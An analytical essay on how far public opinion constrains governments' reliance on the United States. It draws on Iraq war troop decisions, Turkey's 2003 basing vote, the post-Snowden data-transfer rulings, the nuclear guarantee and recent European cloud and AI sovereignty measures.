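Before the Iraq war began, an average of two-thirds of people across 62 countries opposed an attack, according to Baum and Potter's *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015). The table compares each country's opinion of the United States in March 2003, the month the war began, with whether it sent troops by the end of that year. The opinion data come from Pew Research Center's *America’s Image Further Erodes, Europeans Want Weaker Ties* (2003).

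| Country | Favourable opinion of the US, March 2003 | Sent troops in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 50% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 48% | Yes |
| Italy | 34% | Yes |
| France | 31% | No |
| Russia | 28% | No |
| Germany | 25% | No |
| Spain | 14% | Yes |
| Turkey | 12% | No |

Apart from Spain, the countries that sent troops were the ones where people liked the United States most. But Pew Research Center found that only 21% of Poles and 17% of Italians favoured joining the war, and that Spaniards opposed it by 81% to 13%. A better opinion of the United States may have made the unpopular decision less politically damaging for the Polish government.

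In February 2003, 29% of Britons supported an attack on Iraq and 52% opposed it. The prime minister, Tony Blair, still sent 45,000 troops, the largest force after the American one. Canada had equally close ties to the United States but stayed out, and its government gave domestic opposition as a main reason.

Canadians thought only modestly worse of American foreign policy than the British or Australians did. In January 2003, net opinion was minus 12 in Britain, minus 20 in Australia and minus 31 in Canada. In Goldsmith and Horiuchi's averages for the whole period, Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea all had lower opinions than Canada, yet all sent troops. Opinion alone can't explain Canada's decision to stay out. The Canadian government may also have had other reasons and found public opinion a convenient one to give Washington.

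Baum and Potter argue that voters can restrain a leader only if strong opposition parties challenge the policy and the media carry their criticism to the public. Their argument fits Britain, where the largest opposition party, the Conservatives, supported the war. It fits Spain less well, because the government sent troops even though the opposition Socialists were against the war.

Electoral rules may explain some of the remaining differences. Chan and Safran argue in *Public Opinion as a Constraint against War* that some electoral systems give leaders more reason than others to fear losing office over an unpopular war.

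The timing of elections probably matters too. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was campaigning for re-election in September 2002 when he promised to stay out of the Iraq war even if the UN Security Council approved it. Keohane and Katzenstein give this as one of the few cases where hostile opinion may have changed policy. Spanish voters elected the Socialists in March 2004, and the new government brought the troops home. The election came three days after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, so it is hard to know how much the war affected the result.

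### The Turkish parliament's vote

Turkey is the strongest case of public opinion stopping a government from helping the United States. Washington wanted to station 62,000 troops there to attack Iraq from the north. In return, it would have given Turkey $6 billion, some of which Turkey could have used to support $24 billion in loan guarantees (Migdalovitz, 2003, *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress).

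In late 2002, 83% of Turks opposed letting American forces use Turkish bases against Iraq and 13% were in favour. By the time parliament voted, 95% opposed the war, according to Turkey's ambassador in Washington. Members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote no, and more than 50,000 people protested outside the parliament building.

The motion failed on 1 March 2003, although 264 members voted in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstaining. The constitution required a majority of everyone present, which was 267 of the 533. Members leaving the chamber told reporters that the motion had passed, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, but 40 minutes later the speaker announced that it had failed.

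With a margin of three votes, almost anything could have decided the result. Migdalovitz describes several influences besides public opinion:

- The governing party let its members vote as they liked, and 99 of them voted against.
- The president had suggested that the deployment would be unconstitutional without a new UN resolution.
- The army, which had great influence over politicians, did not publicly support the motion until after it had failed.
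- Many members feared that the war would lead to an independent Kurdish state in Iraq.

The motion would very probably have passed if the public had been evenly divided, and probably also if the party had ordered its members to support it. So public opinion seems to have been necessary for the defeat, but it was not enough on its own.

Bulgaria's leaders also wanted to help the United States, partly because they hoped to join NATO. About the same share of people in both countries thought American foreign policy was good for them (15% in Bulgaria and 14% in Turkey), but 66% of Turks thought it was bad for them, compared with 28% of Bulgarians. Most Bulgarians had no strong view of American policy, which left their government free to do what it wanted. Parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions.

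Turkey's refusal was also only partial. RFE/RL reported that on 20 March the same parliament voted 332 to 202 to let American warplanes fly over the country on their way to Iraq. Nearly nine in ten Turks still opposed the war, but overflights are much less visible than 62,000 foreign soldiers, and by then the war was about to start whatever Turkey did.

Public opinion may also have softened once the refusal had consequences. Soon after the vote on the bases, 52% of Turks told Pew Research Center that parliament had made the right decision and 37% said the wrong one. The gap was much narrower than in the earlier poll on the bases, although the questions were different. A government under pressure over American AI might likewise cancel a prominent contract and keep less prominent ones.

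### Snowden and American surveillance

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting foreigners' communications on a huge scale. The next year, Pew surveyed nearly 50,000 people in 44 countries. In nearly all the countries, most people opposed American monitoring of their leaders' or fellow citizens' emails and calls, according to Pew's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones*.

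Opposition was far from universal, though. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. image unharmed by drones and surveillance, global study finds* (2014) that only 18% of Nigerians and 25% of Pakistanis objected, and that in all but six countries at least half of the public approved of monitoring terrorism suspects.

The spying revelations did little damage to general opinion of the United States, which remained far more popular than China (Pennington, *U.S. reputation survives spying revelations, poll finds*, 2014). They did more harm to the US government's reputation for respecting its own people's personal freedoms, which fell in 22 of the 36 countries that Pew surveyed in both years, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy.

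The most important legal consequence in Europe came from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian student who objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States, where American intelligence agencies might see it. On 6 October 2015, the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that thousands of companies used to transfer personal data across the Atlantic (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-362/14 Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, 2015). Woods (2015), in *Safe Harbour key aspects of the ECJ ruling*, describes the case as following Snowden's revelations.

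The court's decision is poor evidence that public opinion matters. The judges aren't elected, and Schrems could have brought the same case even if 90% of Europeans had been happy with American surveillance. He needed a European law that protected his data and a court that could enforce it.

Elected and appointed officials mostly tried to keep the data moving. The European Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too in 2020, after another case involving Schrems. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. European companies depended on American services, so officials had strong economic reasons to restore the transfers each time.

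Users didn't leave in large numbers either, and Facebook continued to grow in Europe after the 2013 disclosures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate the European cloud market 13 years later, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Facebook users who objected to the surveillance would have had to persuade their friends to leave with them, and most of the alternatives were also American.

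### The American nuclear guarantee

The closest existing parallel to a US-controlled AGI may be the American nuclear guarantee. The United States has promised to defend allies such as South Korea, Germany and Poland, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but only the American president can decide to use them. German pilots would drop the American nuclear bombs stored in Germany, but only with American permission.

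Many people in these countries doubt American promises, according to their answers to Pew's 2026 questions about reliability and interests. Those questions didn't mention nuclear weapons, so the answers reflect general doubts about the United States and don't measure how many people think it would abandon them in a nuclear crisis.

About three in four South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. Majorities have supported this for more than a decade, yet South Korea has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build them. Its governments have had good reasons to ignore the polls. A South Korean bomb could bring sanctions, damage the country's trade-dependent economy, and end the American alliance it was meant to back up.

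European politicians have responded to similar doubts in different ways. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, also showed interest in French protection, but its president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Duda's request shows that doubts about an American promise can lead a country to seek more American involvement, because American troops and weapons on its soil make the promise harder to break.

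Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, thought that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed to be 95% sure of it to feel safe. If he was right, the American guarantee can deter an attack for decades even while the people it protects seriously doubt it. Allied governments can accept those doubts as long as the alternatives look worse.

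An American AGI might be harder to tolerate on those terms. South Koreans don't use the nuclear guarantee from day to day, and they may never learn whether the United States would honor it. A hospital in Seoul that relied on an AGI would use it every hour and would know at once if Washington cut it off. But the South Korean government could be even more reluctant to act on public distrust if doing so meant giving up such a useful system.

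### What governments have done about American cloud and AI since 2025

European governments have begun to favour local suppliers in some contracts. In April 2026, the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups led by European companies. The same month, the Dutch government signed an agreement with one of them, Germany's StackIT, which it said would reduce its dependence on suppliers outside Europe. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal agencies and German public broadcasters have included sovereignty requirements in recent tenders. These details come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Reuters report, *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026).

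The amounts are small so far. The Commission's contracts total at most €30 million a year across all suppliers. They also don't exclude American technology, since one of the approved providers is S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French company Thales.

The Commission went further on 3 June 2026, when it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet the standards, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. But Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the plans do not fully exclude American companies. Both could be right if the strictest requirements apply only to the most sensitive government work.

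The proposal came nine days before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so the order can't have caused it, but it may have strengthened the case for the proposal. An executive at T-Systems, a German IT company, said export restrictions on AI models were one reason customers now worry about dependence. She also mentioned the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services, although Microsoft has denied cutting off the court itself.

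Officials and companies have given practical reasons for these measures. According to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), Donald Trump's return to office, American restrictions on some technologies and cloud failures made Europeans more sensitive to their dependence. The technology chief of IONOS, a German cloud company, told Reuters that the real value for customers is not having to worry that someone will switch off their service. That worry is reasonable, though IONOS and T-Systems have an interest in encouraging it because they sell alternatives to American services.

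None of these explanations involves voters. A Danish railway manager who wants a second cloud supplier would want one even if most Danes liked the United States. Public distrust may still help, because a minister can more easily defend a more expensive European contract when the public shares the concern. Keohane and Katzenstein expected a similar indirect effect, in which politicians have little reason to defend the United States once criticism of it is widespread.

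Countries where people trust the United States have also been looking for alternatives. In 2025, most people in South Korea and India trusted the United States to regulate AI. That same year, the South Korean government chose five teams of Korean companies and researchers to develop national AI models, and the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam to build one. Both governments wanted an AI industry at home, models that work well in local languages, and some protection from foreign decisions. A government can want these things even if its public trusts the United States.

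A better test would compare European countries that depend equally on American cloud services but where opinion of the United States has fallen by different amounts. If countries where opinion fell further consistently moved more contracts to local suppliers, even after accounting for price, security threats and recent outages, that would suggest public opinion influences these decisions. No known study has done this.

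Europe is not yet trying very hard to replace the United States as its source of the most powerful AI. Ströbele Romero reports that the European Commission has chosen to focus on using AI in industry rather than developing its own top models. That would leave European governments in control of where their data is stored, but still dependent on American or Chinese companies for the best systems.

### When do users boycott American products?

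People sometimes act on their anger at the United States. Canadians made far fewer trips there in 2025 than in 2024, after Trump imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st state. That drop is a clearer effect on tourism than Keohane and Katzenstein found after the invasion of Iraq. Several provinces also took American alcohol off the shelves of government-run shops.

There is no sign of a boycott of American AI on that scale, and most people abroad who distrust American models still use them, probably because good alternatives are harder to find. A family from Toronto can have just as good a holiday in Nova Scotia as in Maine, and a shopper can buy Canadian whisky. A programmer who gives up Claude or ChatGPT may work more slowly than colleagues who keep using them.

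Chinese companies already offer capable models, some free to download, but people who avoid American AI because they worry about privacy or foreign control may not feel safer with Chinese ones. Canadian or European models of similar quality would give them a real choice, and sales would then be a much better measure of how much people mind depending on the United States.
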